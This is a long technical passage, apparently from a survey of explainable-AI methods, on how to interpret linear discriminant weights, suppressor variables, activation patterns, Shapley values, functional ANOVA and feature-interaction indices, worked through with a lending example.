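Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one simple task. Research on large language models now goes well beyond that, but it explains only parts of a computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, finds a feature direction for each word in a model's vocabulary. To find each direction, it measures how a small change in the activations affects the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, and averages the effect over a thousand texts.

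The model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Exchanging the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, such exchanges produced the expected new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

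A further experiment suggests that these directions miss much of a model's computation. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction in its activations for the "French" one. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active during all these tasks but affected only some of them, so finding a concept in the activations isn't enough to show that the model is using it. Combinations of a few word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

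The spider result identifies an intermediate step but doesn't show how the model gets from "spins webs" to "spider", or from "spider" to 8, whereas the account of modular addition traces the calculation from input to output. The same gap would matter in a credit decision. An auditor might find a direction for financial strain in a lender's network and show that suppressing it changes an applicant's refusal to an approval. The auditor would then know that the direction contributed to the refusal, but not which of the applicant's details activated it, what else in the network counted for or against them, or whether another circuit would have refused an applicant for whom this direction was inactive.

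## Whether a linear discriminant explains itself

LDA's whole computation can be written on one line, which is a reason to prefer it to a network, where it is difficult to find out what is computed. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues consider post-hoc explanation unnecessary for linear and logistic regression, and the same reasoning should cover LDA. A model with two features, small enough to pass any test of transparency, shows how far that reasoning holds.

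### A large weight on an unrelated feature

Suppose half of a lender's past borrowers repaid (y = 1) and half defaulted (y = −1). The first feature, x₁, is income, on a scale where it averages +1 for those who repaid and −1 for those who defaulted. Income also varies with personal circumstances, e, and with the local price level, d, because employers in expensive towns pay more. The second feature, x₂, is the price level itself:

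x₁ = y + e + d

x₂ = d

Both e and d follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of each other and of y. People in expensive towns therefore repay as often as people elsewhere.

Within each class, income has a variance of 2, the price level has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The LDA formula then gives

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], μ₁ − μ₂ = (2, 0)

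w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) = (2, −2)

The constant b is zero, so the score is 2x₁ − 2x₂. The weights on income and the price level are equal in size and opposite in sign.

This weight is correct, because subtracting x₂ removes the effect of local prices from income and leaves a score of 2(y + e). A classifier using income alone gets about 76% of borrowers right, and one using both features gets about 84%, the most any classifier can achieve with these data. The price level alone predicts no better than chance. It is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the class that improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Someone who read the weights as a list of what distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones would wrongly conclude that people in expensive towns default more often.

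LDA can give a feature unrelated to the class a larger weight than a feature that differs between classes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, construct an example with two channels of brain recordings. The class means differ only in the first channel, but the second gets twice as much weight as the first. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

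### From weights to a pattern

LDA computes a score from the features. Haufe and colleagues propose reversing the direction and describing how each feature varies with the score. They write

x = a f + ε

where x and f are measured from their averages, and ε is whatever part of the features is uncorrelated with the score. Multiplying both sides by f and averaging over all cases eliminates ε, which leaves Cov(x, f) = a Var(f). Because f is a weighted sum of the features, Cov(x, f) equals Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features over both classes together. Therefore

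a = Σₓw / Var(f)

The vector a is called the activation pattern. In the lender's data, the difference between the classes adds 1 to the variance of income, so Σₓ = [[3, 1], [1, 1]] and Σₓw = (4, 0). Dividing by the score's variance, 8, gives the pattern (0.5, 0), which correctly locates the signal in income alone. Using the within-class matrix Σ instead gives Σw = (2, 0), which points in the same direction.

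The pattern of an LDA model is always proportional to the difference between the class means. Since w is Σ⁻¹ times that difference, multiplying w by Σ recovers the difference, and using Σₓ instead only changes its length. Anyone can calculate this difference without training a classifier. The pattern is therefore a dependable description of the data, but it contains nothing specific to the model.

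The formula for a holds for any linear score, but it locates the class signal only if the score has separated that signal from the noise. Suppose the lender drops the price level and uses only income as the score. The weights are (1, 0), and Σₓw = (3, 1). The price level now has a non-zero entry, although the score doesn't use it and it is unrelated to repayment. The entry still describes the score correctly, because the score does rise with local prices. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise judging a pattern together with the accuracy of its score. They also note that weights can be used in place of a pattern only when the features are uncorrelated, which they say hardly ever happens in brain data.

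In a simulation, they generated 100 datasets, each with 64 channels, a class signal in some of the channels, and a stronger disturbance that partly overlapped with the signal. The weights of three versions of logistic regression correlated with the signal's true location at 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. Neuroscientists now use the method on real classifiers. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, applied it to LDA models to find out which areas of the cortex had contributed to their decisions, so LDA needed a further method for at least that purpose.

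### Post-hoc methods applied to the same model

Methods for explaining networks could in principle identify the price level as unrelated. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived what many of these methods do in a two-feature problem of the same form as the lender's. The table shows the results of several methods for an applicant who has an income of 3, lives in a town with a price level of 2, and receives a score of 2.

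| Method | Income | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | −2 |
| Shapley values, unknown features drawn independently | 6 | −4 |
| Shapley values, unknown features drawn from matching cases | 2.95 | −0.95 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero | 6 | −4 |
| Change to reach the nearest point on the boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Covariance with the score (pattern before scaling) | 4 | 0 |

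LIME fits a linear model to the discriminant, which is already linear, so it approximately reproduces the discriminant's weights. The second kind of Shapley value accounts for the correlation between the features and is still nonzero for the price level. Knowing only the price level leaves the expected score at its average of 0. But if the income is already known, learning the price level lowers the expected score from 3.91 to 2, and the Shapley value is half of that drop.

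Checking an explanation by removing or scrambling a feature doesn't expose the problem either. If the lender shuffles the price levels among its applicants, accuracy falls from 84% to about 72%, so the feature appears important. Wilming and colleagues found that the pattern and a few related methods, including one that measures how much the average score varies with a feature's value, gave the suppressor an importance of exactly zero.

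In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already tested the methods on larger models. They generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image could contain a class signal in the upper and lower left corners, a disturbance unrelated to the class in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise everywhere. They trained linear classifiers at several signal strengths and checked whether each explanation method scored the class-related pixels above the others.

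At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost perfect, the pattern also came close to a perfect AUC of 1. LIME stayed at about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, and so did permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well. Some methods gave the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, much more importance than the lower left, which contained only the signal.

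The benchmark somewhat favours the pattern, because it counts a pixel as important if its values are related to the class, which is what the pattern estimates. LIME and SHAP are meant to describe the model. The results are strong evidence against using their scores to find features related to the class, but not against using them to learn what the model responds to. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on a model can be useful, for instance in debugging.

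### Correct weights and mistaken readings

Defenders of transparent models can reply that the weight of −2 is exactly right, because if the price level rises by 1 and income stays the same, every applicant's score falls by 2. The mistake is to treat this fact about the function as a fact about the world.

This reply is sound but too weak. When LDA's assumptions hold, as they do here, the score is the log of the odds of repayment, and the weight on the price level also describes a strong, real relation between the price level and repayment among people with equal incomes. Among people with an income of 1, the chance of repayment is 88% at a price level of 0, 50% at 1 and 12% at 2, because the same income is worth less in an expensive town. The price level has no relation to repayment when income is ignored.

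Even so, a feature's weight doesn't show in what sense the model "uses" it. Giving the price level a weight removes it from the score, 2(y + e), so the lender approves half of the applicants at every price level. If an auditor objected to that weight and the lender switched to income alone, it would approve about 74% of applicants in towns with a price level of 1 but only 26% in towns with a price level of −1, although both groups repay equally often. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about hiring. A non-zero weight on sex or race doesn't by itself show whether a model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from another feature.

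Haufe and colleagues therefore reject the idea that simple models are interpretable without knowledge of how their training data arose. They think the standard reading of linear and additive models relies on an unstated assumption that features are independent. They argue that researchers should establish what a user needs to know and state it as a formal problem before designing a method and testing it on data with known answers. One criterion they propose is the statistical association property, which requires that any feature a method marks as important be statistically related to the target. They consider this necessary for using explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new relationships or choose where to intervene.

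The call to state problems explicitly is convincing, but this criterion suits some purposes better than others. Because it considers features one at a time, a method that meets it would have to mark both numbers in modular addition as unimportant, although they alone determine the answer. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that in nonlinear problems the information about the class may lie entirely in the dependencies between features. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs also needs to know that the classifier uses the price level.

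### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) names a similar choice between two kinds of Shapley values. Interventional values, which draw unknown features independently of the known ones, are true to the model because they credit only the features the model uses. Observational values, which draw unknown features from cases that match the known ones, are true to the data. The paper uses two applications with real data to argue that neither kind is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose.

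Observational values respect how the features vary together, but they still explain the model's score, not the class, so calling them "true to the data" can suggest too much. When the lender uses income alone as its score, the applicant with an income of 3 and a price level of 2 gets observational values of 2 for income and 1 for price level, even though the price level is unrelated to repayment. These values are also harder to compute because, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out, they require estimates of how the model's average output depends on the known features.

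Neither version shows what would happen if a feature changed in the real world. If prices rose by 1 in the lender's example, incomes would also rise by 1, and the score would stay the same. Predicting this requires knowing that prices affect incomes and not the reverse. For linear models, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the ordinary observational values are the same whether one feature causes the other or a third factor causes both. Values computed with causal knowledge can differ between these cases.

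For the original model with both features, the readings answer different questions about the price level:

| Question | Reading that answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does the score change if only this input changes? | Weight, interventional Shapley value | It falls by 2 per unit |
| Does the feature help to predict repayment among people with equal incomes? | Weight, if LDA's assumptions hold | Yes |
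| Does the score vary with the feature across applicants? | Pattern | No |
| Do the two classes differ in this feature? | Difference between class means | No |
| Would changing local prices change who repays? | Causal knowledge | No |

A lender checking its software needs the first answer, and an economist studying default needs the fourth or fifth. A refused applicant may need more than one. "Your town is expensive" is an accurate reason for a low score, but without the comparison to people with equal incomes, the applicant may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

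### Unstable weights

Correlated features cause a second problem, which can occur even when every feature is related to the class. Suppose the lender has two measures of income, one from tax returns and one from bank statements. Within each class, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is c = 0.95. If the class means differ by δ₁ on the first measure and δ₂ on the second, LDA gives the first a weight of

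w₁ = (δ₁ − cδ₂) / (1 − c²)

and the second a weight of the same form with δ₁ and δ₂ exchanged. The denominator is only 0.0975, so small differences between the means have large effects:

| Difference in means, tax returns | Difference in means, bank statements | Weight, tax returns | Weight, bank statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.54 | −0.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.46 | 1.54 |

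If the true differences are both 1.0 and the lender estimates them from 100 borrowers per class, one of the two weights will be negative in about a quarter of samples, even if the lender knows the covariances exactly. The sum of the weights changes little, from 1.03 in the first row to 1.08 in the others. Someone who is one unit above average on both measures therefore gets almost the same score from all three models despite their contradictory weights, which is an example of the Rashomon effect among linear models.

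Haufe and colleagues report that brain recordings from the same person in a single session often produce considerably different weights, while the patterns stay relatively stable. In the lender's case, the class means are also nearly the same in all three rows. Unstable weights can be stabilized by collecting more data or treating the two measures as one. Neither helps with a suppressor, whose weight stays just as large even in an unlimited sample. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the misleading weights were highly stable across datasets.

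Penalties that push weights towards zero don't solve both problems either. Dropping one of two nearly identical measures of income barely reduces accuracy, though which one is dropped may be a matter of chance. Dropping the price level lowers the lender's accuracy by eight percentage points, so a penalty tuned for accuracy will tend to keep it. Without a remedy of this kind, a lender that retrains its LDA every month could count an applicant's bank statements in their favour one month and against them the next, while its decisions hardly change.

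## How interactions are defined and scored

LDA's score contains no interactions, so its weights are hard to interpret only because its features are correlated. Tree ensembles and multi-layer networks add another problem, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others, and a list with one number per feature can't show this.

### Two models with the same scores

Suppose a lender sends an application for manual review if exactly one of two sources, the tax office and the employer, confirms the applicant's job. This rule is the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂, where x₁ = 1 if the tax office confirms the job and x₂ = 1 if the employer does. Each source confirms half of the jobs, independently of the other.

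If both sources confirm an applicant's job, the output is 0. The average output over all applicants is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when only one answer is known, so neither feature has an effect on its own. The average falls to 0 only when both answers are known, so the interaction is −1/2. The Shapley formula splits this equally, giving each feature −1/4.

The additive function 1 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 has the same average, the same output at (1,1) and the same Shapley values there, but its scores come from two separate effects of −1/4 each, with no interaction.

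| x₁, x₂ | Exclusive-or: output | Exclusive-or: Shapley values | Additive function: output | Additive function: Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | −1/4, −1/4 | 0 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | +1/4, +1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4, +1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | +1/4, +1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4, −1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4, −1/4 | 1 | +1/4, +1/4 |

In the additive function, each confirmation makes a review less likely, which is what someone who sees only the first row would probably conclude. In exclusive-or, a confirmation from the tax office prevents a review if the employer also confirms the job and causes one if the employer doesn't. At (0,0), the additive function returns 1 and exclusive-or returns 0.

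Scores for several applicants would give the reader a hint of an interaction, because x₁ = 1 always scores −1/4 in the additive function but scores −1/4 for some applicants and +1/4 for others in exclusive-or. With twenty features, though, the reader couldn't tell from this variation which other feature was responsible. Enouen and Liu (2025) prove in *INSTASHAP* that Shapley values can answer every question about a class of models if and only if no model in the class contains an interaction.

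### The decomposition for any number of features

The functional ANOVA decomposition (short for "analysis of variance") gives every set of features a term of its own. It uses the same averages as the Shapley formula, where v(T) is the average output when only the features in T are known. The term for a set S is

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For one feature this is v({1}) − v(∅), the separate effect. For a pair it is

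f₁₂ = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The last term is positive because subtracting both single-feature averages removes the overall average twice. For three features, the formula starts with the average for all three, subtracts the averages for the three pairs, adds back the single-feature averages and subtracts the overall average. Mathematicians call this alternation inclusion-exclusion. Each term equals v(S) minus the terms of all smaller sets within S, so the terms for all sets add up exactly to the model's output.

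If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. The interaction accounts for all of that variance in exclusive-or and a third of it in the AND example.

The terms depend on what the method substitutes for unknown features. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1), if unknown features are set to a baseline of 0, the output is 0 until all three are known. The product is then a pure three-way interaction, with a three-way term of 1 and all other terms 0. If unknown features are instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, all eight terms, including the overall average, are 1/8.

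The number of terms is the main practical obstacle. Twenty features have 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets in total. The term for a single pair takes little computation because it needs only four averages. But the full list is too long for anyone to read, and for most models it becomes impractical to compute not far beyond twenty features.

### Dependence between features

When features depend on one another, the decomposition has two versions, which correspond to the two kinds of Shapley values. The marginal version draws unknown features independently of the known ones, and the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values.

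The conditional version can give a nonzero interaction for a linear score, such as the lender's LDA score 2x₁ − 2x₂, where x₁ is income and x₂ is the local price level. For the applicant with a score of 2, the expected score is 3.91 when only income is known, and 0 when only the price level is known or when neither is known. The conditional interaction is therefore 2 − 3.91 − 0 + 0 = −1.91, although the formula does not multiply income by the price level. The marginal version gives an interaction of 0.

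When features are correlated, the variances of the terms may also no longer add up to the variance of the score. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) derives the terms for two correlated normal features. For the score x₁ + x₂, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the conditional version gives separate effects of 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂ and an interaction of −0.5(x₁ + x₂). The variances of these terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, while the score's variance is 3. Each separate effect includes the part of the other feature that can be predicted from its own, and the interaction subtracts this excess.

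Enouen and Liu therefore distinguish synergy, in which features produce an effect jointly, from redundancy, in which they carry overlapping information. They classify a term as synergy if its covariance with the model's output is positive and as redundancy if it is negative. The interaction here has a covariance of −1.5, so it is redundancy. Conditional Shapley values mix the two because they divide every term equally among its features, whether it comes from synergy or redundancy.

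Enouen and Liu also suggest, as a practical check, that Shapley values are generally trustworthy on a dataset where an additive model can match the black box's accuracy. The lender's LDA model shows a gap in this check. It passes because it is additive, but the price level's entire conditional Shapley value of −0.95 is its half of the −1.91. This is consistent with Enouen and Liu's proof that some additive models have conditional interactions when features are correlated.

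Giles Hooker proposed a version in 2007 that avoids such artefacts. It requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its features. An additive score then has no interactions, even when its features are correlated, which fits the definition of an interaction as the part that no sum of simpler functions can reproduce. However, the terms can no longer be computed one by one through inclusion and exclusion, so a program has to solve for them together.

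### Three ways to compress the terms

An interaction index scores sets of features only up to a chosen size, usually single features and pairs. With twenty features, that gives 210 scores. The definition of the index must also specify how these scores account for interactions among three or more features.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that the four Shapley axioms leave many indices standing once they are extended to pairs, so every proposal needs something more to single one out. The product x₁x₂x₃ at (1,1,1), with a baseline of 0, shows how much the choice matters:

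| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Total | What singles it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | Recursive axiom |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | Interaction distribution axiom |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | Best fit to all subsets |

The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single features. Its recursive axiom defines the score of a pair as the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its value when the other is absent. If x₃ is always present, the product x₁x₂x₃ reduces to x₁x₂ and x₁ gets 1/2. If x₃ is absent, the product is 0 and x₁ gets 0. The pair x₁ and x₃ therefore scores 1/2, as do the other two pairs. The index violates efficiency, since the single-feature and pair scores add up to 5/2 while the output is 1.

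Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restore efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with an interaction distribution axiom. Under this axiom, if a model consists of one pure interaction, no set smaller than the chosen maximum size gets any of it, except the interacting set itself. The single features in the product therefore get 0, and by symmetry the three pairs share the output of 1 equally. A pair's score can also be computed as its interaction given the features that arrive before both of its members, averaged over all orders of arrival. In the product, x₁ and x₂ interact only if x₃ arrives before both, as it does in a third of the orders.

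Faith-Shap adds pairs to the weighted linear fit that KernelSHAP uses for Shapley values. For each subset, the scores of the features and pairs inside it should add up to something close to v, and they must match exactly for the empty and the full set. Let a be the score of each feature in the product and b the score of each pair. Matching the full set requires 3a + 3b = 1. The predictions for subsets of one and two features are a and 2a + b, where the true values are all 0. Subsets of both sizes have equal weight here, so the method minimises

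3a² + 3(2a + b)²

which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. The negative scores don't mean that any feature lowers the output. They offset the pair scores, which would otherwise predict too much for subsets of two. The sum of squared errors is 1/6, half that of Shapley–Taylor.

Supporters of Faith-Shap and of Shapley–Taylor each have an example in which the other method gives poor scores. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that produces nothing unless at least two take part. Each person adds 1 to the result, and friction subtracts 0.1 for each pair. Faith-Shap gives every person 0.95 and every pair −0.091, close to the way the task was built. Shapley–Taylor gives every person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and then divides the whole result of 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair gets +0.1, as if people worked better together. If friction is 0.2 per pair, the total is 0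 and so is every Shapley–Taylor score.

Dhamdhere and colleagues point to majority voting. With three voters, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, although no voter can carry a decision alone. Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each voter 1/3. This makes sense because two votes reinforce each other if the third voter is against and make each other redundant if the third is in favour, and these effects cancel out on average. An index limited to pairs cannot show both effects, but the full decomposition does, with +1 for each pair and −2 for the three voters together.

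The right index depends on how the reader will use the scores. Faith-Shap suits readers who want to estimate the output when some features are missing. Shapley–Taylor suits those who want single-feature scores free of interactions, provided they don't treat its pair scores as purely pairwise. Dependence between features affects these indices as it affects Shapley values. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), Shapley–Taylor is guaranteed to give a score of zero to features the model ignores if it uses marginal averages, but not if it uses conditional ones.

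### Pure, partial and full effects

In December 2024, Fumagalli and colleagues first released a framework that uses the decomposition to sort many existing explanation methods. It classifies methods by how they fill in unknown features (from a baseline, the marginal distribution or the conditional one) and by how much of the higher-order interactions their scores include. Pure effects exclude these interactions, partial effects include a share of them, and full effects include them entirely. The framework also separates methods by whether they explain a single output, the variance of the outputs or the model's accuracy, and by whether they score single features, groups or interactions.

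For exclusive-or at (1,1), the pure effect of x₁ is 0, which is the effect of learning x₁ when nothing else is known. The partial effect is the Shapley value of −1/4, for learning x₁ at a random point in the order. The full effect is −1/2, for learning x₁ when x₂ is already known. All three are correct. For a pair in the product x₁x₂x₃, the pure interaction is 0 and the full interaction is 1. The indices give 1/3 and 1/2, which are two compromises between these values.

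Pure, partial and full effects can differ greatly in real models. Fumagalli and colleagues ran a sentiment-analysis language model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect, while its partial and full effects were positive because it reverses the effect of "bad". In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mostly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

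*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements to simplify explanations. Its algorithm splits the cases into regions in which the different kinds of effect agree. For exclusive-or, separating the applicants by x₂ is enough. Among those whose employer confirms the job, the output is 1 − x₁, so the pure, partial and full effects of x₁ at 1 are all −1/2. Among the rest, the output is x₁ and all three effects are +1/2. The approach works best when a few features account for most of the interactions. An exclusive-or of ten features, which returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1, would need 512 regions.

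### Searching for interactions across a whole model

Before scoring interactions for one decision, an analyst may want to know which features interact anywhere in the model. A rule or tree branch that combines two features doesn't prove that they interact in the model as a whole, because interactions in different rules or branches can cancel. For example, AND and OR each contain an interaction, but their sum is x₁ + x₂, which contains none. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) gives this reason and another, that a rule with several features may only reflect the separate effects of correlated features.

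Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed a measure that uses the model's outputs instead, the H-statistic. For features j and k, the analyst computes the average output at each case's values of the two features, drawing all other features from the data. Call this Fⱼₖ. The analyst then computes the corresponding averages for each feature alone, Fⱼ and Fₖ, and shifts all three functions so that they average 0. The statistic is

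H² = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

with both sums over the cases in the data. It measures the share of the pair's joint effect that their separate effects can't account for. H² is 0 for any additive model, 1/3 for AND and 1 for exclusive-or, again with independent features that are 1 half of the time.

A related version of H² tests one feature against all the others together to show whether it interacts with any of them. A large value can still arise by chance, because a flexible model may fit interactions to noise. Friedman and Popescu therefore fit more ensembles to artificial data without interactions, compute H² for each, and check whether the original value is unusually large by comparison.

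The statistic does not measure how much an interaction affects the output. In the score 10x₃ + 0.01 × XOR(x₁, x₂), the features x₁ and x₂ have an H² of 1, although they hardly affect the output. The statistic also takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 cases and 20 features, each of the 20 single-feature functions and 190 pair functions takes a million runs of the model, or 210 million in all.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, avoid running the network at all. Features can interact only where they enter the same nonlinear unit, so the method looks for units in the first hidden layer that give several features large weights:

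1. For each unit, multiply the absolute weights along every route from the unit to the output and add up the products. This estimates the unit's influence.
2. Sort the unit's input weights by absolute size and take the top two features, the top three and so on as candidate sets.
3. Score each candidate by the unit's influence times the smallest absolute weight in the set, since a set can interact only as strongly as its weakest member.
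4. Add up the scores of each set over all units and rank the sets.

With 20 features and 100 hidden units, this produces at most 1,900 candidates instead of over a million. Tsang and colleagues report that their method detected interactions about as well as the best existing methods, or significantly better, depending on the type of interaction.

The weights show which features could interact, but those features don't always interact. For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂) only adds its inputs, because their sum is never negative. The method still gives the pair a score of 1 if the unit's influence is 1. Using absolute weights also hides cancellation between units. The ranking is therefore best used to choose a short list of feature sets, which the analyst can then test by altering the inputs.

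### Second derivatives and leaking interactions

Gradients can also be used to score interactions in a single decision by a network. If two features interact, the slope of the output with respect to one depends on the value of the other, so the second derivative with respect to both is not zero everywhere. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) builds on this with Integrated Hessians, a method named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives.

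The method applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives feature i a score, and this score is itself a function of the input. The second application divides that score among all the features, including i. For two different features, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The total interaction score for features i and j is Γᵢⱼ + Γⱼᵢ, and Γᵢᵢ is what remains for feature i alone. All the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

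Networks with ReLU units are made of linear pieces, so their second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist, and all interactions come from the kinks where those pieces meet. A ReLU network can therefore compute exclusive-or exactly and still get an interaction score of 0 if the score is based on second derivatives. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, so their method explains a slightly different network.

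A more serious problem, which also affects smooth functions, is that methods of this kind include some of the effect of interactions in the scores of single features. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) show this in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) had earlier studied it in theory. The 2026 paper uses the example x₁ + x₁x₂². At (1,2), with a baseline of (0,0), the output is 5. The feature x₁ contributes 1 alone, x₂ contributes nothing alone, and the interaction contributes 4.

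| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional ANOVA with the same baseline | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley formula applied twice | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.44 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

Integrated Hessians assign more than half of the interaction to the single-feature scores. A reader would conclude that x₂ has a sizeable effect of its own, although it has no effect when x₁ is 0. The scores add up to the output in every row, so checking their sum would not reveal the error.

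The leak arises because the second application moves both features back towards the baseline. Integrated gradients first give x₁ a score of 1 + 4/3, where 4/3 is its share of the interaction. This share shrinks as x₂ falls but also as x₁ falls, so the second application attributes part of it to x₁ alone.

Baniecki and colleagues instead hold x₁ at its value and measure how much of its score depends on the other features. The score of x₁ is 7/3, but it falls to 1 when x₂ is at the baseline, so 4/3 is due to x₂. The score of x₂ is 8/3, and it falls to 0 when x₁ is at the baseline. These directed scores leave 1 for x₁ alone and 0 for x₂ alone, and the two shares of the interaction, 4/3 and 8/3, add up to 4. The same procedure can extend other attribution methods to pairs, as long as they can run on inputs with some features removed. With Shapley values, the score in each direction is 2, and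 their sum, 4, is the Shapley–Taylor score.

Whether to split the interaction as 2 and 2 or as 4/3 and 8/3 is a separate dispute. Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to equal shares because one feature may activate an interaction early in the move from the baseline while another matters only later. They divide the interaction according to how it builds up during that move. On a German credit dataset, this changed the priority ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. The intermediate steps are possible inputs for continuous features such as income, but a yes-or-no feature such as having a checking account has no halfway point. Belahcen and Mussard fill the gap by mixing the outputs at the two ends, so an unequal split then depends partly on inputs that no applicant could have.

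## Whether post-hoc methods recover learned interactions

An index such as Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap defines what an interaction score means, but it doesn't guarantee that software can find the interactions in a trained model. Researchers can check whether the software finds them only where they know the right answer, and they first have to decide what that answer should describe.

### Three targets of recovery

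Suppose borrowers tend to default when they have both high debt and an unstable income, while either one alone adds little risk. A lender trains a network on 500 past loans, too few to reveal this pattern, and the network's score is nearly additive. An explanation method then runs the network on a few thousand altered applications, fits a simpler function to the outputs and reads interactions from that function. The process that produced the data, the network and the simpler function can each contain different interactions.

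If the method reports no interaction between debt and income, it describes the network correctly, because the network failed to learn the interaction that exists among borrowers. Conversely, a flexible model may fit an interaction to noise, and a method that describes the model correctly has to report that interaction.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee the right interactions, because an interaction concerns how the slope for one feature changes with another. In *Meta-ANOVA*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) estimate a slope by running a model at two nearby points and dividing the difference in output by the distance, then repeat the step for a second feature to see how the slope changes. They prove that these estimates approach the true values as the training data grow, provided the model approaches the true function everywhere. But their bound on the squared error gets weaker with each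 feature in the interaction, because each one adds a square root. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.0001 in the model allows a squared error of 0.01 for a slope, 0.1 for a pair and about 0.32 for a triple. The bound is not the best possible, but some loss is to be expected in general, because small ripples in a function can change its slopes a lot while barely affecting its predictions.

### A benchmark with known functions

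*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) tests the recovery of interactions separately for the true function and for fitted models. Its August 2026 benchmark has seven scenarios with interactions. Each scenario has eight features, which take values between 0 and 1, and some of these features play no part in the function.

| Scenario | True function |
|---|---|
| One pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
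| Negative pair | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ |
| Exclusive-or | XOR(x₁, x₂) + 0.5x₃ |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | As "one pair", with x₁ and x₃ strongly correlated |

Oh first applied the explanation methods to each true function, so any error had to come from the method. Oh then trained a random forest, boosted trees (XGBoost) and a multi-layer network on 3,000 noisy cases from each function, and applied the methods to those models.

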